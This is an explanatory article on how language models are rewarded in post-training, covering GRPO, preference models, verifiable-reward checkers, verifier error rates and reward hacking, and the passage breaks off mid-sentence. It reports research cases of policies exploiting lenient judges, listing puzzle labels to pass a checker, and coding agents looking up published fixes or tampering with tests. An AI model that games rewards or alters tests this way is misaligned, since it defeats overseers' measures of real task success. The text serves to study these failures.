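# Learned Reward Models and Verifiers: Where One Ends and the Other Begins

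## How language models are rewarded in training

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025) lists three post-training methods in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the question-and-answer format; fine-tuning on preferences, which mostly shapes style; and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

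Preference training usually uses rewards, and training on checkable tasks always does. A reward is a number assigned to a response, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce responses with higher rewards. The reward may come from a second model that has learned what people tend to like, from a program that compares an answer with an answer key, or from something in between, such as a language model that runs code before grading. The source matters because the model learns to produce whatever gets a high reward, including responses that scored highly by mistake.

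### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model being trained, the situation is a prompt, and the action is a response. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four steps. First, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Second, a program or a learned model gives each response a reward. Third, the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. Fourth, it adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

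Training repeats this at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports drawing 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, 512 in all, for 10,400 steps. The policy learns from its own attempts and their rewards, without worked solutions, so, as Rad and colleagues point out, a prompt it never answers correctly offers nothing to reinforce.

The comparison in the third step needs a baseline, some idea of what reward to expect on this prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used older algorithm, gets one from a separate value model, a network that predicts the coming reward and is usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and takes the average reward of the group as the baseline. Each response *i* gets an *advantage*:

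A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the policy writes four responses, and a program scores each response 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
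| D | 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The four rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The update makes A more likely and the other three responses less likely. In the basic version of GRPO, every word of a response gets the same advantage, so a muddled step in response A is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

A response's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. If three of the four had been right, each right one would have received an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in this kind of training, that such uniform groups are common even when the rewards are accurate.

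GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a response. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from a *reference model*, typically a copy of the policy from before this phase of training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text.

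The advantage formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used rewards from a learned model, and DeepSeek's later reasoning work used the same algorithm with rewards from a program.

### Preference models

Much of what people want from a response has no answer key. No program can settle which of two letters of condolence is the kinder, but a reader can usually say which one he prefers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. Raters compare pairs of responses, the developers train a *preference model* on those choices, and the policy then trains against the preference model's scores. (Much of the literature calls it simply a reward model.)

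The preference model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, *r*. It is typically a pretrained language model with a small extra network on its last layer. Since the raters supply choices and no numbers, the training needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, gives in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

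Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so the predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 1.31 if the rater preferred B.

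The formula has two consequences. First, the scores have no natural zero, so a score of 2 does not mean that a response is good or correct; it has meaning only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. GRPO handles this well because subtracting the group mean removes any constant that the preference model adds, and *DeepSeekMath* presents the algorithm's match with comparison-trained models as an advantage. Second, the preference model is trained to predict raters' choices, so if raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a well-trained model will correctly predict that choice by scoring the wrong answer higher.

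The comparisons can also come from a language model instead of people. To train the preference model for its R1 system, DeepSeek-AI had one of its earlier language models compare each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs whose averaged scores differed clearly. A preference model trained this way approximates another model's estimate of what people like. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", which seems fair.

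### A program in place of the learned model

For some tasks a designer can skip the guess. If a school arithmetic problem has the answer 408, a few lines of code can pull the last number out of a response and compare it with 408. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, gave this arrangement the name that stuck: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe keeps the RLHF objective and swaps the learned model for a function *v* that returns a fixed amount α if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The policy trains to maximise

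v(prompt, response) − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the strength of the brake. The team set α to 10 after pilot runs and used PPO, so RLVR does not depend on GRPO any more than GRPO depends on RLVR.

The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, with three kinds of checks. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the code extracted the final number and compared it with the answer key. For MATH, a harder collection, it used a more flexible answer match. For instructions with explicit constraints on the text, a separate function for each type of constraint tested whether the response met it. The gains were modest and came on the kinds of tasks that were checked. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve.

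The idea behind RLVR is older than the name. *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simpler form of earlier methods that trained on the results of running code, and credits prior work that used answer matching only for mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. In the first phase of that project, DeepSeek trained a base model using only rewards computed by programs. One reward was for a correct final answer or for code that passed a set of test cases, and the other was for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

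DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it judged that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs and that retraining them takes a lot of compute. It still used them for general conversation, where it had no program that could replace them. It therefore trained a single system with both sources of reward.

### Two meanings of "verifier"

The word "verifier" causes considerable confusion because its usual meaning changed within a few years. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used it for a trained language model. The team, at OpenAI, had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the first model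 wrote 100 candidate solutions and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest. This raised performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The scores were used only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, classifies these verifiers as outcome-supervised reward models, which puts them closer to preference models than to programs.

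By the time of *Tulu 3*, a verifier was a function, attached to a prompt, that returned yes or no by a fixed rule. *DeepSeek-R1* lists "a reliable verifier" among the things that reasoning training needs, and the verifiers it had used for reasoning were programs of this kind. But elsewhere the same paper calls its rule-based program a "reward model". Gupta and Joshi use "verifier" for both rule-based programs and reward models, and sort verifiers by whether they compare an answer with a reference, execute the response, or have a language model judge it.

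A *checker* is a program that assigns the reward by a fixed rule. A *model-based verifier* is a model that predicts whether a response is correct. Cobbe and colleagues used both. They labeled responses by comparing them with an answer key, then trained a model on those labels to assess responses to problems without a key. Many later designs also combine the two, and using one word for both obscures where a learned estimate replaces the fixed rule.

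### Counting wrong verdicts

Both kinds of verifier make mistakes, in two directions. A *false positive* is a wrong response that earns the reward. A *false negative* is a correct response that does not. Take a checker and give it 100 correct and 100 wrong responses, with these invented results:

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct responses | 88 | 12 |
| 100 wrong responses | 5 | 95 |

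The false negative rate is 12 in 100, or 0.12, and the false positive rate is 5 in 100, or 0.05. A single number often stands in for the pair: *J*, or Youden's index, which Rad and colleagues take from a statistical measure of 1950. It is the rate at which correct responses pass minus the rate at which wrong ones pass:

J = 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83

It also equals 1 − 0.12 − 0.05. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. One that passes correct and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0, whether it passes nearly everything or nearly nothing. A verifier with a J below 0 passes wrong responses more often than correct ones.

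With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response receives 0.88 on average from this checker and a wrong one receives 0.05. J is the difference between these averages, the extra reward a correct response receives on average. Because training compares responses within a group, the policy learns from this difference. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether training improves or degrades the policy.

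Two checkers can have the same J but different false positive rates. A laxer checker that passed 97 of the correct responses and 14 of the wrong ones would also have a J of 0.83, with almost three times as many false positives. J also doesn't measure the share of rewards that go to wrong responses, which depends on how often the policy is right. In the table, 5 of the 93 rewarded responses are wrong, about 5%. If the prompts get harder and the policy answers only 100 in 1,000 correctly, a checker with the same error rates rewards 88 correct responses and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the rewards are mistakes.

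All these figures also depend on a definition of "correct". Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by the final answer alone and called those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning false positives. A designer who wants only the final answer would count those solutions as correct. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that an error rate presupposes a choice of what the reward is meant to track.

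### Reward hacking

The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, and every reward, learned or programmed, is a stand-in for it. *Reward hacking* occurs when the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. In a well-known example from video games, a boat went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* on a given set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

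Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 by the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. A robot that switched from the two rooms to the attic would gain reward and do worse, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such switch exists. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, but it rarely is. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. When the set of policies is finite, other proxies can be unhackable too.

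This is a strict standard, as they acknowledge, because a harmful switch anywhere in the set is enough to meet it, even if training would never make that switch. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition tied to a starting point. They consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and count a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two. For example, a policy might solve 40% of its tasks before training, climb to 60%, and then slide to 50% while its measured reward keeps rising to the maximum. The slide from 60% to 50% is enough to make the rewards hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, and it is also reward hacking in the everyday sense.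 It does not count under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, because the policy still solves more tasks than the 40% it started with.

The effect can also occur without training. When Cobbe and colleagues let their model-based verifier choose among more and more candidate solutions, the share of problems solved rose up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall. Adding candidates can only raise the top score or leave it unchanged, so past that point the system was picking higher-scoring solutions that were correct less often. The researchers attributed the decline to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

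It does not require a learned reward either. The *Tulu 3* team trained on grade-school math with rewards computed by a program, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. As they weakened the penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point, the average score across all their benchmarks typically dropped. The program checked final answers to word problems, and the loss was in abilities it did not test.

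## The range of reward signals, from preference models to proof checkers

Many rewards fall between a pure preference model and a pure program. We can locate their learned parts by splitting every reward into the same four steps: a criterion (what to check), evidence about the response, a reading of that evidence against the criterion, and a score. For the multiplication problem whose answer is 408, the criterion is that the final answer equals 408. The evidence is the last number in the response, the reading is a comparison of that number with 408, and the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

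In the table below, a step is *fixed* if a person or a written rule settles it in advance, and *learned* if it depends on the output of a trained model.

| Kind of reward | Criterion | Evidence | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Learned from raters' choices | The response alone | Learned | Learned |
| Judge without a reference | Fixed instruction, open to the model's interpretation | The response alone | Learned | Learned |
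| Rubric judge | List of items, written by a person or a model | The response alone | Learned, item by item | Fixed formula over the items |
| Model-based verifier with an answer key | Fixed key | The response beside the key | Learned | Learned verdict, often turned into 1 or 0 |
| Tool-grounded judge | Fixed instruction or rubric | Fixed tools, learned choice of what to run | Learned | Learned |
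| Model-written checker | Learned: a model writes the code | Fixed once the code exists | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hand-written answer checker | Fixed key and matching rule | Fixed extraction from the response | Fixed | Fixed |
| Test suite | Fixed tests | Fixed: the response's code runs | Fixed | Fixed |
| Proof kernel | Fixed formal statement | The proof that the policy wrote | Fixed rules of logic | Fixed |

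A judge without a reference is a language model with an instruction such as "decide whether this solution is correct". A rubric judge checks the response against a list, which for a medical answer might include "names the drug" and "warns about the dose", and a formula adds up the items met. A verifier with an answer key decides whether the response agrees with the key, so it can match 1/2 with 0.5. A tool-grounded judge collects evidence from outside the response, for example by running code or searching the web. With a model-written checker, a language model writes a program, which then checks responses without the model.

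A proof kernel, the small core of a proof assistant such as Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Gupta and Joshi note that someone still has to turn the intended problem into the right formal statement.

The split also separates two mistakes that a single error rate combines. A rubric judge can misread a response, or it can read the response correctly but apply a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against a weak medical judge. Over the run, the share of newly credited rubric items that the responses had not met grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge read the responses more accurately and showed no such trend, but it applied the same rubric, and other judges working without the rubric still preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

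### One task under five rewards

Suppose a prompt asks for a report of at most 200 words on a town bridge, including the dates when the council approved it, when it opened, and when it closed for repairs. The correct dates are 4 March 2019, 12 June 2021 and 9 October 2023. The policy writes 212 words of clear, confident prose, 12 over the limit. It gives the approval date exactly as above, gives the correct opening date in a different format (June 12th, 2021), and gives the wrong closure date (9 November 2023).

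A *preference model* returns a single number, which is probably high because the report reads well. Raters who never looked up the closure date could not have marked a report down for getting it wrong, and few raters count words, so the model learns little about either kind of error from their comparisons. Its strength is that it responds to the quality of the prose even though nobody has written down what good prose is.

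A *rubric judge* might have five items, one for each event and its date, one for length, and one for clarity. It can confirm that each event has a date, but it can assess whether the closure date is right only from what the model retained from training, and few models will have retained the repair history of a town bridge. The model can also easily mistake 212 words for 200 if it doesn't count them, so the report could well get full marks. If the designer rewrites an item as "gives the closure as 9 October 2023", the judge will probably catch the error, but the rubric is then an answer key split into separate items.

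The *model-based verifier with an answer key* is given the three dates. It should accept June 12th, 2021 as the same day as 12 June 2021, and reject the November closure and any report that swaps the approval and opening dates. The key doesn't cover length or style, so a dull 600-word report with the right dates passes.

A *hand-written checker* counts 212 words and rejects the report every time for exceeding the limit. It then searches for the three dates as the key gives them. It finds the approval date, misses the opening date because of the format, and correctly fails to find the closure date. A better program would parse both formats, but its author would have to anticipate them. The more serious weakness is that the program accepts a nine-word response consisting only of the three dates, because it contains every string and stays under the limit.

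A *tool-grounded judge* can run a word counter, search the council's website and find the closure notice of 9 October. It needs no answer key, so it is the only one of the five that could check the closure date if nobody had prepared the facts for that prompt. But the check works only if the model runs the counter, searches for the right bridge and reads the page correctly. If the search returns a newspaper article of 9 November about the repairs, the judge may mistake the article's date for the closure date and approve the error.

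### Whether these kinds form one line

The table runs roughly from learned to fixed, with preference models at one end and proof kernels at the other. It is not a single scale, because a signal's criterion and its way of reading responses can each be learned or fixed. A model-written checker applies a learned criterion with fixed code, while a verifier with an answer key uses a learned model to compare each response with a fixed answer. Neither is more programmatic than the other, and they fail differently. If the model that wrote the checker got the task wrong, the checker repeats the error on every response. A verifier that misreads one response may read the next one correctly.

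Some rewards fit none of the nine rows. Gupta and Joshi cover methods that drop the checker and reward a response by the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. The reference answer and the scoring formula are fixed, but the probability comes from the model being trained.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, compares rewards for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a software project. It uses three qualities instead of one scale. *Scalability* is whether a developer can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the signal reflects. *Robustness* is whether the verdicts remain reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and as the policy trained on them keeps improving.

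The team argues that most existing methods achieve only two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour of the code, are scalable and relatively robust but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a policy learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive to review every response.

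This description of the trade-off is useful but too neat. The four steps help show where each loss occurs. Tests lose faithfulness in the criterion, because someone had to choose a few behaviours to stand for all the others, while judges lose robustness mainly in the reading. But unit tests are only relatively robust, since the same paper reports agents that looked up the published fix or tampered with the tests. A judge is faithful only where the response itself contains the evidence. The rubric judge in the bridge example could assess the prose but could not establish when the bridge closed. The two qualities also overlap, because the team defines robustness as the reliability of faithfulness.

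The team also cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about what programs do, as independent support for the view that a perfect verifier is unattainable. The theorem does rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. But a verifier can still judge particular programs correctly, and a check can require a proof along with the code, so the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the team's.

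A model may play a large part in building a reward even when all four of the reward's steps are fixed. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team builds its test suites. The process starts with a change that a software project has accepted and the report of the problem that the change solved. An automated pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its earlier state, and writes a script that runs the tests. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If they do not, a model revises the script.

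Another learned model then judges whether the project's instructions are clear and whether its fixed tests match them. Some tests in such collections check something unrelated to the task, and some require misspelled output. Matching tests to instructions was the harder judgement. The version of the judge that did best at it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81.2 against human labels, compared with 90.8 on whether the instructions were clear.

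### Which way verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier mostly rejects correct responses or mostly accepts wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. In much of the evidence, they find that programs are too strict and models too lenient, as a designer might expect if the kinds formed one line, but they reject this pattern as a rule.

On mathematics, at least 99% of the responses that rule-based answer checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86 to 93% of correct responses. On general science questions, where answers take more forms, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct responses. Rubric judges tend to make the opposite error, giving credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. One study compared a weak judge with the verdicts of several frontier models. On medical rubrics, it put the judge's false positives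 at 10.3% and its false negatives at 6.8%. On science rubrics, the gap was wider, at 19.8% against 4.4%.

Exceptions occur in more than one family. One program that checked logic puzzles tested only whether the predicted labels were right, not whether the policy had found the rule behind them. It therefore accepted answers from policies that had learned to list the labels one by one, which one model did on up to 74% of the hard tasks. When language models wrote tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which makes it stricter than most rule-based checkers.

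Each of these exceptions comes from a single study, and the AceMath figures are based on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting correct ones. A signal's family still supports a reasonable first guess at the direction of its error, but the exceptions show that the guess needs to be checked by measurement before anyone trains on the signal.

The survey cites *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the usual pattern. The paper directly compares a rule-based checker with a model-based verifier by counting each one's errors on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the 500 problems of MATH-500, a selection from the MATH collection.

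| | Correct responses refused | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Model-based verifier | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

In one case, the checker rejected a correct answer for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The response gave 0.028672, which equals the key's 448/15625, but the rule expected a fraction. The model-based verifier wrongly accepted a response to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The response had miscopied the problem and then repeatedly printed an empty answer box.

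The percentages are shares of all 500 responses, so they understate the false positive and false negative rates used to calculate J. Cai and colleagues report that this model scored 52.0% on MATH-500 before training. If the same share of responses was correct here, about 260 were correct and 240 wrong. The model-based verifier would then have accepted 179 of the correct responses (69%) and 168 of the wrong ones (70%), which puts J at about zero. The exact split hardly matters, because with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives among 500 responses, no split gives a J above 0.04.

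So this verifier's verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. But the rule-based checker had the answer key, while the paper describes the model-based verifier as receiving the problem and the solution, and doesn't mention a key. In the table's terms, the model was a judge without a reference, and it had to work out the answer that the checker could look up. The result therefore doesn't show that models read answers worse than programs do. The paper's other experiments use a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model, or the same one with the key, might do much better.

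### Predicting a test result without running the tests

Running a software project's tests requires a working copy of the project and its dependencies, usually in a container built for that project. Many projects, especially private and old ones, have no such setup or no usable tests. Instead of running tests, two recent systems train a model to predict what the results would be.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, had coding agents attempt tasks from several public collections and labelled each attempt by whether it passed the tests. They then trained a language model to read the full record of an attempt and answer YES or NO. When the model scores a new attempt, no test runs. The score compares the log-probabilities ℓ that the model assigns to the two answers:

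r = exp(ℓ_YES) / (exp(ℓ_YES) + exp(ℓ_NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares two verdicts on one response rather than two responses. Unlike a preference score, 0.75 is supposed to be meaningful on its own, as a 75% chance that the attempt passes the tests.

Whether the scores can accurately be read that way mattered in training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their model that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the team used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement, while the other made training unstable and then caused it to collapse.

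Two other measures differed between the versions. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The better version had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual chances of success, was about a third of the other's.

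The explanation is plausible because a model only has to rank one good attempt first to pick a winner, while reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt in the group. AUC is probably the more important of the two measures under GRPO, because comparing scores within the group cancels any error that shifts or stretches them all in the same way but does not correct a wrong ranking. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, so it cannot settle which measure caused the collapse.

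The amount of training data also mattered. A version trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of a version trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing among more attempts could lower the share of tasks solved, a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues had found in mathematics. Using the finished model to choose among one agent's attempts raised the agent's result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 51.6% to 62.0%. The team also reports a 3-point gain in reinforcement learning over counterparts that relied on test execution.

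*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for evidence. Its verifier receives the problem report, a reference patch (a set of code changes that fixes the problem) and the policy's patch. It first writes two to four questions, such as where in the project the repair should take effect and what else could break. For each question, a copy of the model searches the project's files with read-only commands and returns a short answer with its evidence. The model then assesses both patches and all the answers, and outputs 1 or 0, which a formula like SWE-RM's turns into a score. In the table's terms, the verifier is a tool-grounded judge with an answer key, trained to imitate a test suite.

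Searching the project can help the verifier recognize a correct patch that looks unlike the reference. In one case from the plotting library matplotlib, the policy's patch passed the tests but had a different structure from the reference patch. An earlier verifier that did not inspect the project scored it 0.035, and the new one scored it 0.996. On a balanced set of 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, the new verifier reached an AUC of 81.0, where 50 is guessing, against 66.7 for the best earlier open-source verifier. *Dockerless* also reports an AUC of 78.3 for a version that did no searching, so the collected evidence accounts for 2.7 points of the 14.3-point lead.

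Both systems give a pass-or-fail verdict, as a checker does, but without running the code, which is what makes a checker's verdict useful. Their training labels come from tests, so if a test suite accepts wrong patches, the model learns to accept them too. The model also makes its own errors. With an AUC of 81.0, it scores a failing patch above a working one in about 19 of every 100 pairs.

Zeng and colleagues examined whether such predictions can replace tests in training. Starting from the same partly trained model, they ran reinforcement learning once with rewards from their verifier and once with rewards from real test runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench.

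| | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| After training on predicted results | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| After training on real test results | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Training with the verifier worked nearly as well as training on real test results. The verifier took about 180 seconds per verdict, compared with 2,308 seconds for the average attempt, and it did not require a container for each project. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the policy trained on real test results also worked inside the full project environment, while the other did not. Reinforcement learning added at most 3.6 points in either case. With gains this small after only 50 training steps, the near-tie is weak evidence about longer runs, which would give the policy more time to find patches that the verifier wrongly accepts.

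## What a programmatic checker guarantees

A program's verdict seems more certain than a model's, and people often call it a guarantee. "Guarantee" can refer to any of four properties.

### Four properties

Suppose a designer writes down a property that a response should have, such as "the final answer equals 408", and writes a program to check it.

- *Repeatability*: the same input always gets the same verdict.
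- *Soundness*: the program accepts nothing that lacks the stated property.
- *Completeness*: the program accepts everything that has the stated property.
- *Fit*: the stated property is the intended task. Any difference between the two is a *specification gap*.

Soundness and completeness describe how accurately the program checks the stated property, while fit describes how well that property matches what the designer wants. A false positive can therefore come from an unsound program, which accepts a response without the property, or from a specification gap, where the response has the property but still fails the task. A false negative can come from an incomplete program or from a property that is stricter than the task requires. Debugging can fix an unsound or incomplete program, but fixing a specification gap requires a better property.

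A program's verdicts are repeatable with almost no extra effort, provided nobody changes the software around it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of answer checkers, fixed the version of one parsing library because its behaviour differs between versions. Time limits can also change a verdict if the machine is busy. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. If a program consistently rewards the same wrong answer, that consistency helps a policy learn to trigger the mistake.

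Whether a checker's mistake counts as unsoundness or as a specification gap depends on how the designer words the property. If the property is "passes these 12 tests", a suite of those 12 tests is sound and complete by definition, and all its mistakes are specification gaps. The same suite is unsound if the property is "returns the right output for every input". The same responses earn the reward under either wording, so a claim that a checker is sound means little unless it states the property.

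### Comparing answers

An answer checker works in three steps. *Extraction* finds the answer in the response, for example by taking the last number or the contents of a marked box. *Normalisation* removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. An *equivalence* check then tests whether the result equals the answer key, by comparing the text character by character, comparing numbers within a tolerance, or using computer algebra.

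Suppose the answer key is 1/2 and the response ends "The answer is 0.50." Extraction might return "0.50." with the full stop attached. If normalisation removes the full stop, a numerical comparison accepts the answer, but a text comparison still rejects it. If normalisation leaves the full stop in, the checker may fail to read the number.

Xin measured how often such failures occur, without asking anyone to grade answers. The method rewrites an answer key in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative. Xin applied 43 kinds of changes, including some that do alter the meaning, to 4,990 answer keys and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers are settings of the open-source library math-verify. One looks for answers in LaTeX, the usual typesetting code for mathematics, and the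 other looks for plain expressions.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs that got a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage checker: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
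| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

Few of math-verify's failures came from difficult mathematics, and it mostly needs better normalisation. For example, both of its settings accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. The three-stage checker needs a better parser, because it accepted every rewrite it could parse and crashed or stopped without a result on the rest.

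The four figures, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, are less comparable than they look. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrites it supports, so the number of rewrites varied from 22,953 to 31,266, even though Xin calls the inputs identical. Xin also made up 2,000 of the answer keys to cover rare forms such as sets. Without those, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%, and the two best checkers swap places. The two math-verify settings can be compared more directly because both were scored on the same 31,266 pairs. They disagreed on 49.9% of them, so a single setting can reverse about half the verdicts on rewrites like these.

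A policy in training won't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so these rates don't predict how many of its correct responses a checker would reject. Rates from fixed sets of outputs come closer. Gupta and Joshi's figure, that checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct mathematics responses, comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They also cite *TinyV* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Both papers support the conclusion that answer checkers are far from complete.

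Their soundness is better, with one instructive exception. Xin also gave the checkers answers that were off by one. Three of the four rejected all of them. The three-stage checker rejected all 1,081 whose key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose key was 10,000 or more. The cause is its tolerance, which allows a relative difference of 0.01%:

|answer − key| ≤ 0.0001 × |key|

The checker accepts any answer within 0.01% of the key. For a key of 500, the answer can be off by at most 0.05, so 501 fails. For a key of 40,320, it can be off by about 4, so 40,321 passes. A tolerance like this is reasonable for rounded decimals but wrong for counting problems, where the answer is a whole number. The overall false positive rate on these answers was 16%, but you can't tell from that average that the checker accepts every off-by-one answer when the key is above 10,000 and none when it is below.

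### Running tests

A test suite runs the code in a response on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, but a programmer usually wants the code to be correct on every input. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a suite might try a dozen. A program that only looks up those dozen sums in a stored list would also pass.

More tests catch more wrong programs, but they can also reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report two studies of this. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined MBPP, a similar set. Its original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection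 only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

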